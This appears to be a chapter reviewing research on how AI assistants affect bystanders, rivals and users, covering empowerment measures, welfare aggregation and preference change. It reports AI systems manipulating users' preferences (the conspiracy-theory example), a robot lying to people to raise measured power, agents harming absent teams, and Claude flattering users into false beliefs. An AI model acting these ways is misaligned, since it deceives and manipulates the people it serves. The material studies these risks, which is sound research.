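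Yang and colleagues tested this joint objective in 110 variations of the hallway grid. The assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Those 106 cases are close to a single result repeated many times, because all 110 variations had the same walls, boxes and starting positions. Only the key and the goals moved, and the assistant couldn't see the goals, so it had little reason to behave differently from one variation to the next. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway itself, where it kept the assistant from pushing the box across.

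The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. (An appendix to the first version gives 51 layouts with an increase and 55 without, or 48 per cent.) Where the bystander's empowerment increased, it ended up only about 2 per cent above the level reached with a random assistant. So the joint objective mostly prevented harm to the bystander and did little else to help.

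The bystander also collected more reward under the joint objective, but the user collected less than with an assistant that served only the user. The first version describes this as a failing, since the assistant is there to help the user. The revised version says that an assistant that accepts this loss to the user may be better aligned with the values of society as a whole. Whether the loss is acceptable probably depends on the size of each effect. Few people would object if a hospital robot took slightly longer to help a nurse because it kept a corridor clear for patients.

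The assistant would need to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues doubt is realistic when there are many of them. An unweighted sum over the user and bystanders would also give the user less influence as the number of bystanders grew. With 99 bystanders, the user would count for 1 per cent of the assistant's objective.

### Rival companies and absent teams

Researchers have also begun to measure how agents built on language models affect others. Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, had eight such agents each run a company in a simulated market for 500 days. They then repeated the simulation with a fixed set of rules in place of one agent, while the other seven agents stayed in the same companies and could adapt. The effect of agent $B$ on a rival $A$ is

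$$\theta_{B \to A} = S_A(\text{with } B) - S_A(\text{with the rules in } B\text{'s place})$$

where $S_A$ is the profit or loss that $A$ finishes with, including the resale value of its stock. The table gives averages over three sets of economic conditions, in thousands of dollars.

| Agent | Own result compared with the rules | Effect on seven rivals together | Effect on all eight companies |
|---|---|---|---|
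| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 | +467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23 | +134 | +157 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | +109 | +56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55 | −518 | −573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

Astra and Sol improved their own companies' results by similar amounts but had opposite effects on their rivals. Sol spent more on marketing and capacity and took more orders, so its rivals lost more revenue than they saved by cutting back. Astra's rivals also lost revenue, but they saved more than they lost. A ranking based only on the agents' own profits would have put Sol slightly above Astra.

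The totals are more reliable than the effects on particular rivals. The average effect was larger than its typical variation between runs in only four of the 56 ordered pairs of agents. The totals also depend on the reference policy, although this seems to matter less. When Yan and colleagues replaced the rules with a company that never changed its initial settings, the total effect kept the same sign for seven of the eight agents.

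Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores exclude consumer welfare. If a company cuts its prices, its rivals may lose money while everyone who buys the product gains. Agents trained to avoid causing their rivals losses might therefore keep prices high.

People who are absent are easy to overlook in the same way. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave language-model agents separate tasks in shared software where the obvious way to do a colleague a favour would break an absent team's work. Of the favours the agents did, 43.7 per cent harmed that team, although a safe alternative always existed. The rate ranged from 0 to 75 per cent across models and conditions.

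### No common unit of wellbeing

Yan and colleagues could add up gains and losses because every company's result was in dollars. Wellbeing has no such unit. Economists usually represent what a person wants with a utility function $u$, which gives a higher number to whatever she prefers, and they use averages of it to represent her choices between gambles. But the function

$$u'(x) = a\,u(x) + b, \qquad a > 0$$

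represents all the same choices. Nothing Ben does could show which of the two is his real utility function.

Doubling all of Ben's figures wouldn't change his choices, but it can change the total when we add his figures to someone else's. Suppose again that Ann gains 4 from the funnel and Ben loses 3, a net gain of 1. If we double Ben's figures, he loses 6 and the result is a net loss of 2. Because Ben would make the same choices either way, we couldn't work out which figures to use by collecting more data about them.

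Adding up people's gains and losses requires a common unit, but each person's scale can start anywhere because the constant $b$ cancels out. The starting points do matter for a rule that favours the worst-off person. If Ann scores 10 and Ben scores 6, the rule favours Ben, but adding 5 to all of Ben's scores would make it favour Ann, even though neither person's situation has changed.

One way to get a common scale is to give each person's worst outcome a value of 0 and their best outcome a value of 1. This treats a mild preference the same as a strong one. Suppose the robot can play either jazz or classical music, Ann slightly prefers jazz, and jazz gives Ben a migraine. Jazz is then worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and classical is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Ben.

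Another way is to use how consistently people choose. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study AI systems whose decisions affect many people with different preferences. They use a standard model in which a person picks $y$ over $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(y) - u(y'))}}$$

If a woman picks her favourite option 88 per cent of the time and a man picks his 62 per cent of the time, their utility differences are 2 and 0.5. Adding their utilities therefore gives her preference four times the weight of his. That is fair if she cares four times as much, but he may have chosen less consistently only because he was tired.

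Heitzig and Potham start from probabilities rather than utility functions. A person's capability to attain a goal always lies between 0 and 1, so there is no arbitrary scale to choose. They point out that this also rules out "utility monsters", imaginary beings who get so much utility from everything that maximizing total utility would mean giving them all there is.

But the probability that someone attains a goal doesn't measure how much the goal matters to them. A bedridden patient who can choose whether to press a call button has 1 bit of power from it, and so does a healthy visitor who can switch a lamp on or off. The patient would lose far more if the robot moved the button out of reach than the visitor would if it moved the lamp. People's scores also depend on how many goals the designer lists for them. If the designer lists four goals for Ann and 1,024 for Ben, her score can't exceed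 2 bits, while his could reach 10.

Each extra bit represents a doubling of a person's options, so adding up bits already gives some priority to people with few options. An extra door adds 1 bit for someone who has one door and 0.32 bits for someone who has four. If there were no alcove and the trolley had to block two doors, the total left would be 3 bits if both doors were Ann's or both were Ben's, and about 3.17 bits if each of them lost one.

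### A garden and a fence

If we have settled on a scale, a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955 seems to support adding up the effects on different people. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that if a society ranks gambles by the usual rules of expected utility, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, then its ranking must come from a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

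Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show how much the weights can matter. In their experiment, three agents cross a grid one after another and lose 1 for every step. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 if anyone walks through it. The acting agent, which goes first, gives a weight of 1 to itself and to agent 3, and its behaviour depends on the weight it gives to agent 2:

| Weight on agent 2 | What the acting agent does |
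|---|---|
| 0 | Walks through the garden |
| 1 | Walks around it |
| 10 | Builds a fence around it, at a cost of 50 |

The fence is presumably there to stop agent 3, who would otherwise take the shortest path through the garden. With a weight of 1, preventing a loss of 20 doesn't justify losing 50, but with a weight of 10 the same loss counts as 200. The fence becomes worthwhile at a weight somewhat above 2.5 (50/20), because it also makes agent 3 walk farther.

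If we count everyone equally, the fence leaves the group at least 30 worse off, though it isn't necessarily a mistake. A gardener might say that nobody has a right to trample her plants to save a few steps, and a high weight is one way to take that view into account. But a weight applies to all of agent 2's losses, including ones that agent 2 has no special claim to avoid.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could also use the weights to do damage. An agent with a negative weight on a person would gain by making that person worse off.

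### A limit on each person's loss

A designer can keep the weighted sum and add a limit on how much any one person may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues write this as

$$\max \sum_n w_n U_n \quad\text{subject to}\quad U_n \ge b_n \text{ for every person } n$$

where $w_n$ is a person's weight, $U_n$ is their welfare and $b_n$ is the floor below which it may not fall. They prove that the solution also maximises a weighted sum without floors, in which people who would otherwise have fallen below their floor get extra weight.

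Suppose the robot can funnel Ann with any probability $t$ it chooses. Ann gains $4t$ on average and Ben loses $3t$. With equal weights and no floor, the robot always funnels her, because $4t - 3t$ is largest when $t = 1$. If a floor limits Ben's average loss to 1, the robot funnels her a third of the time. A weight of 4/3 on Ben makes this an optimal choice, since $4t - \tfrac{4}{3} \times 3t$ is zero for every $t$. The extra weight therefore follows from the size of the loss the floor has to prevent, so a designer doesn't need to guess a figure such as 10.

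Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors, or minimum welfare levels for each person, using the choices of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. They measured each person's welfare relative to a model that picks between two answers at random. Maximising total welfare left some people worse off than this baseline, as did the standard method of training on everyone's pooled choices. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped as the floors rose. Most of the drop came from the few people whose floors affected the result.

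Protecting a few people from loss can make the result much worse for everyone else. Suppose 99 people prefer one answer to a question and one person prefers the other. If nobody may do worse than they would under a random model, the system has to toss a coin, and all 100 people get the answer they dislike half the time. If each person may instead fall below the random model by up to a fifth of the most they could have gained over it, the system can give the majority's answer 60 per cent of the time.

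The worst-off rule sets everyone's floor at the highest level that all of them can reach together. In the doll experiment, applying this rule moved the doll towards the agent who had farthest to walk. The rule's weakness is that no gain to others, however large, can justify even the smallest loss to the worst-off person.

### Protecting the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham's formula lies between a sum and the worst-off rule. If $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ in bits, the power of the whole group is

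$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Each person contributes a penalty that shrinks as their power grows, and the positive parameter $\xi$ determines how quickly it shrinks. In the table, a robot chooses between three plans that give different amounts of power to Ann, Ben and a third person, Cara.

| Plan | Ann, Ben, Cara (bits) | Sum | Worst-off person | $P$ with $\xi = 1$ | $P$ with $\xi = 2$ |
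|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 1.42 | 4.42 |
| Uneven | 5, 5, 2 | 12 | 2 | 1.68 | 3.96 |
| Extreme | 10, 10, 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The sum favours the extreme plan, and the worst-off rule favours the even one. The formula favours the uneven plan when $\xi = 1$ and the even plan when $\xi = 2$.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. The group's power must depend only on how much power each person has, not on who they are, and it must rise when anyone's power rises. If a person has the same power in two situations, how much they have must not affect which situation is better. Adding somebody with unlimited power must leave the group's total unchanged, so that a few very powerful people can't make up for the weakness of the rest. Making every goal harder to attain by the same factor for everyone must not reverse any comparison between situations. Moving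 power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total, provided the stronger one doesn't end up with less power than the other. The logarithm comes from a further axiom, which requires one person's power in two unconnected situations to add up.

They then prove a result about a person's last bit of choice. Suppose $k + 1$ people have 1 bit each, and the robot reduces one of them to 0. No increase in the others' power can make up for this if

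$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

The proof compares the total penalty before and after the change. Before the change, the total is $(k+1) \times 2^{-\xi}$, which is at most 1. Afterwards, the total is more than 1, because the person with no bits contributes a penalty of 1 and everyone else adds a positive amount, however powerful they become.

The protection is weak when $\xi$ is small. With $\xi = 1$, it protects a person against gains to only one other person. If there are two others, the robot may take away Cara's last bit as long as Ann and Ben both rise from 1 bit to more than 2 (from two attainable goals to more than four). To protect one person against gains to eight billion others, the designer would have to set $\xi$ to about 33.

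A value that high would also block ordinary trade-offs. The formula treats the last bit like any other, because adding the same number of bits to everyone never changes which situation is better. A person who falls from 11 bits to 10 while others who started at 11 gain therefore gets the same protection as one who falls from 1 to 0 while others who started at 1 gain. Losses of less than one bit are also protected, though less strongly. With $\xi = 33$, if nine people have 15 doors each, the robot is not allowed to close one door for one of them, however much that would help the other eight.

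Heitzig and Potham admit that their axioms may seem extreme, and defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights. But a minimal right normally guarantees people some basic level, and someone with 14 doors out of 15 is probably well above it. Floors like those of Wojtowicz and colleagues seem closer to a minimal right, because they don't affect people who stay above them.

The formula also conflicts with Harsanyi's condition when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the robot could follow the extreme plan with probability one third and the even plan otherwise. On average, Ann and Ben would have 5.33 bits each and Cara would have 2. If people judge a gamble by the average number of bits it gives them, Ann and Ben prefer this to the uneven plan and Cara is indifferent. With $\xi = 1$ and the other settings also at 1, Heitzig and Potham's robot would still choose the uneven plan, because the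 gamble might leave Cara with nothing. Someone who thinks fairness concerns how people actually end up will agree with this choice, but someone who thinks the robot should respect what everyone would accept beforehand will not.

A similar question arises when people's power changes over time. Suppose Ann has 4 bits of power and Ben has none, and they swap places every day. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power at each moment and then add up the moments, so taking turns scores the same as Ann always having 4 bits and Ben always having none. They mention an alternative that calculates each person's power over a lifetime before combining people. With $\xi$ above 1, the other settings at 1 and no discounting, the alternative ranks taking turns higher. They chose the first method mainly for practical reasons, including that it gives a figure for the combined power of everyone alive at a given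 time.

Both methods assume a fixed list of people. If the list could change, each birth would lower the group's power unless the new person had unlimited power, because everyone else on the list adds a penalty. Removing the dead from the list would raise the group's power, so the robot would gain from a death. Keeping them on the list with hardly any power would avoid that, but births would still add a penalty. Heitzig and Potham expect such difficulties in very large settings, along with disputes about who counts as human.

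## When an action changes what someone wants or believes

Suppose the robot in Ann's corridor has a fifth action. The robot leaves every door and room as it was, but persuades her that room D, which was worth nothing to her, is worth 20. She then opens D instead of A. She is 14 better off by her new wants, because A would have given her only 6, but 6 worse off by her old ones.

| Effect of the persuasion | By Ann's old wants | By her new wants |
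|---|---|---|
| Change in expected return | −6 | +14 |
| Expected counterfactual harm | 6 | 0 |
| Change in empowerment | 0 | 0 |

Her goal-attainment power doesn't change either, since she can still enter the same four rooms. A robot that maximised her return, as measured by her new wants, would persuade her rather than use the funnel, which gives her only 10. A robot that maximised her empowerment would be indifferent to whether she was persuaded, so it would persuade her if that saved it a single step. The version of empowerment that counts only differences in worth rises from 1.58 to 2 bits, because Ann now has four levels of worth to choose from instead of three.

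The robot could persuade her by getting her to like what is in D, such as a drum kit, or by telling her that D holds something it doesn't. The lie is easier to judge, because the room she finds will be worth nothing to her by either her original wants or her later ones. If she comes to love the drums, it is much less clear whether the robot has harmed her.

### Which wants should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by letting a person's reward function change as events unfold. They write $\theta$ for her cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, and an AI system's actions can alter it. Over $H$ steps, the system's score is

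$$U = R_{\theta}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Each term is the reward for one step, as judged by $\theta$, and someone has to choose which $\theta$ to use at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The table applies them to a robot that can only persuade Ann or leave her alone.

| Wants that count | Robot's choice | Main fault |
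|---|---|---|
| Those she starts with | Leave alone | Can lock in wants she would have outgrown |
| Those she ends with | Persuade | Any lasting influence can justify itself |
| Those she has at each moment | Persuade | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Indifferent | Ignores later costs |
| Those she would have had without the robot | Leave alone | Gives no credit for improving on them |
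| Those she has at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leave alone | May permit little except inaction |
| One set that the designer picks | Depends on the set | The designer has to know which set is right |
| Every set she could come to have | Leave alone | Often only inaction passes |

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets the highest total by exposing him, if it plans at least three steps ahead.

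Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the change lets the person get a higher long-run average reward, judged by her new wants, than the best she could have had by her old ones, a system that maximises her reward at each moment will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. For example, if Ann visited the corridor daily and got nothing for a week while the robot won her over to drumming, she would lose 42, but three more visits would make up the loss.

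Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait may please a user today and reduce her trust in later recommendations, so a system that plans one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further ahead doesn't. Judging actions by a person's initial wants can also go badly. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants most of all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wants pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

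The most cautious standard asks whether a policy $\pi$ is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of wants the person could come to have:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the expected total reward as measured by $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Persuading Ann fails the test because, by her old wants, it is worth 0 and leaving her alone is worth 6. The funnel passes because a room A worth 10 is better than one worth 6 by either set of wants.

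This standard also forbids a lot of influence that people welcome. Suppose D holds a piano, Ann has never cared for music, and the persuasion consists of lessons that leave her loving it. The figures are the same as before, so the robot may not teach her. Carroll and colleagues point out that retelling an example can reverse our judgement of it without changing its mathematics. If so, no rule based only on the figures can separate teaching from manipulation. They conclude that each of the eight standards either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. They take some comfort, though, that people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing wants.

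Designers face the same difficulty when people's moral judgements shift while they give feedback to an AI system. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests reweighting the feedback if the change is legitimate, and using noise-tolerant methods if the answers merely fluctuate. To choose between these, a designer needs to know why the answers changed.

### Wants that survive reflection

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply to Carroll and colleagues that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. They describe preferences as layered, from immediate wants through practical goals and identity to values. One of their constraints limits conflict between the layers. A system might breach it by encouraging a woman to earn more for her family until she hardly sees them.

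Another constraint requires reflective endorsement:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole course of events, $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at its end, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how much she would then prefer some readily available alternative. The designer sets the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

This constraint doesn't stop the robot from persuading Ann, because her final preferences are the ones the robot gave her, so she doesn't regret choosing D. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on influence to prevent manipulation, and those limits would have to protect her. A designer could use the preferences Ann would endorse if she reflected without the robot's influence, but would then have to work out what those are.

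A designer could also ignore what Ann wants and protect her agency directly. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that an AI system might count as pre-empting people's agency once it can predict their choices with, say, more than 30 per cent accuracy. By that test, Ann had no agency before the robot arrived, because anyone who knew what she wanted could predict that she would open A.

### Wants that shrink to fit

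People's wants also change with their circumstances. In a fable by La Fontaine, a starving fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are unripe. In the title chapter of his 1983 book *Sour grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster asked why satisfying wants should be the test of a just choice if people adjust their wants to what they can get. Judged by the fox's wants, keeping him from the grapes doesn't harm him. Elster thinks the fox would still have been better off with the grapes.

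The robot could have this effect on Ann by locking door A until she came to think the room worthless. She then loses nothing from the lock if we judge by her new wants, because B would be her best room even if door A were open, but she loses 1 if we judge by her old wants. Her empowerment falls from 2 to 1.58 bits whatever she thinks of room A, so a measure that ignores wants detects this loss, although it did not detect the persuasion.

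Sen documented something similar among people living in deprivation, who may lower their expectations to cope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to giving people with greater needs less help merely because they are easier to satisfy. Sen's concern goes further than Elster's. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster's account describes only how a want changes and uses no objective idea of wellbeing. It therefore gives us a reason to distrust the fox's contempt for the grapes, but doesn't establish that the grapes would be good for the fox.

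Nussbaum lists central capabilities that everyone should have. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, she accepts that the list goes against many preferences that women have had about their own lives. She answers the charge of paternalism partly by saying that the political goal is to provide the capabilities, which women may decline to use. A robot that followed her view would unlock door A but wouldn't push Ann through it.

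Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), argues that many adapted preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that a person's own appraisal of her preferences shows which ones are. This fits someone who can no longer climb mountains and is glad to have discovered chess, but it works less well for someone whose standards for judging her preferences have fallen along with her hopes.

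### False beliefs and lost knowledge

Carroll and colleagues include both wants and beliefs in a person's cognitive state, but we can check a belief against something outside the person. For example, if Ann thinks there is a piano in room D, someone can look in the room to check.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in what others know or believe that isn't an explicit part of the acting agent's objective. For example, if a robot throws away the chocolate cake in the fridge without telling anyone, people may still expect cake after dinner. If it changes someone's password, she no longer knows how to get into her account.

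They adapt the considerate reward, which gives a robot credit for other people's expected return, to people who can't see everything. The term added on the robot's final step becomes

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\, \mathbb{E}_{V}\big[V(h, s')\big]$$

where $h$ is what the person has observed and $s'$ is the final state. In a kitchen, $s'$ determines what is in each cupboard, and $h$ determines which cupboard she opens first.

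In the experiments, a robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks, and puts everything away. A robot with no added term puts everything in the corner cupboard, which is quickest. A robot that assumes the person can see inside closed cupboards puts everything in the other cupboard, which would be more convenient for her if she knew it was there. A robot that considers what the person has observed gives up 4 units of its own reward to return everything to where she expects it. The table shows how much reward the person loses in five tests.

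| What the robot considers | Needs dishes | Needs utensils | Needs dishes, checks one cupboard | Wet floor | Expired food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own task | 7 | 0 | Can't finish | 10 | 8 |
| Her return, if she could see everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Her return, given what she has observed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the wet-floor test, the other two robots knock over a warning sign, and the person slips. In the last test, they leave a cupboard open, so she sees food inside, eats it without knowing it has expired, and falls ill. The third robot closes the cupboard. Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible policies by hand for these tests.

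The method also has a weakness in the expired food example, where the robot protects her by keeping her ignorant and its reward gives it no reason to prefer warning her. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method penalises false beliefs only indirectly, when they lower her return.

### The same doors with the wrong signs

Suppose the robot swaps the signs on doors A and D while Ann is away. Each door still leads to its own room, so her empowerment is still 2 bits. Empowerment is a channel capacity, which is a maximum over everything she could do, including opening the door marked D to reach room A, even though she has no reason to try that. Changing a password doesn't reduce her empowerment either, because the new password is one of the things she could type.

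Goal-attainment power depends on what Ann would actually do. With the signs swapped, she would still reach B and C but not A or D, so her score falls from 2 bits to 1. The robot can calculate this only if its model of her behaviour includes her beliefs. In Heitzig and Potham's framework, behaviour depends on the current state of the world, so the state has to record what Ann has seen.

If a robot's measure of human power depends on what people believe, the robot also has a reason to change those beliefs. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot built to increase human power might make people believe falsehoods about one another when the truth would leave them less able to attain their goals. Suppose a fallen tree blocks a path, and Ann and Ben can move it only together. Each would come if they expected the other to, but each correctly expects the other to stay at home. If the robot tells each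 that the other has decided to come, they both turn up, clear the path and gain power.

Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and the robot's own model of it. A large enough penalty would discourage many lies. But it might not discourage this one, because people made the lie true by believing it. Each expected the other to come, so each came. The penalty also wouldn't stop the robot from lying about what is in room D, because it only covers beliefs about people's behaviour.

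### Conversations with Claude

In the Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not authentically reflect her values, or her actions are misaligned with them.

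A conversation seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, or a user might hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to it. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a loose test with so few levels.

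About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1 per cent of those about software. The distorted beliefs usually came from Claude flattering users by agreeing with what they already thought, and seldom from invented facts.

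Beliefs also showed signs of actual distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and actions did in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent romantic or family messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since many people never return to report a regret. But some regrets may come from sound advice that turned out badly.

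They also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share of thumbs up was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and for those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. It was below average when there were signs that users had actually judged or acted against their own values, probably because regret was often one of those signs.

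By contrast, when people were asked what they want from AI in general, 18 per cent opposed AI that tries to influence users, either because they wanted to make their own decisions or because they wanted it to be impartial (*What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 2026). A company that trains a model on ratings relies on what users want and believe after the model has influenced them. However, Sharma and colleagues found that a standard preference model, which scores possible answers during training, did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

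Sharma and colleagues write that disempowerment concerns "outcomes, not capacities", so their definition is quite different from a loss of channel capacity. If Claude drafts a public comment that misstates a user's view, she is disempowered even though she could have written her own. In effect, they judge a person's beliefs by their accuracy, and her judgements and actions by whether they fit her own deeper values, which is close to asking what she would endorse on reflection. By this definition, the robot disempowers Ann if it gives her a taste for drumming that isn't authentically hers, but not if it locks three of her doors and she understands her situation and acts on her values in the room that is left.

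The study has no baseline, so unlike a randomised experiment, it can't show what users would have believed or done without Claude. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised experiment in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. This shows that Facebook had been influencing them, but not whether their political views were better before or after they gave it up.

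### Forming one's own values

Someone who thinks agency includes forming one's own values can say that Ann's 2 bits don't measure what the robot took from her. She can still open any door, but the robot has decided which one she will want to open. Sharma and colleagues hold a view like this. They think each person must discover her own values, and that even a well-meaning AI system risks disempowering people if it substitutes its own judgement for theirs. On this view, piano lessons differ from manipulation even when the figures are the same, because lessons give Ann experience she can judge for herself, while flattery tends to stop working once she sees through it.

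Those who put wellbeing first can reply that nobody forms values unaided. Parents and schools shape children's wants before the children can consent, and Kanwal and Tran note that public-health campaigns deliberately try to change wants that come from addiction or misinformation. We approve of such influence largely because we think it improves people's lives. Honest reflection can also lead people to a miserable way of life, and a test of how they formed their values would not detect the problem.

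This seems right about what makes many changes good or bad, but it doesn't follow that a robot should act on its own account of wellbeing. A robot that is sure drumming would be good for Ann has a reason to make her want to drum, by any method that works. If the robot is wrong, she may no longer be able to correct it, because it has changed the wants that would have made her object.

The robot could ask her beforehand which influences she would accept. That would distinguish lessons she requested from a campaign she didn't, but people change their minds about what they have agreed to. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Whichever instruction the assistant follows, it overrides one of her own decisions.
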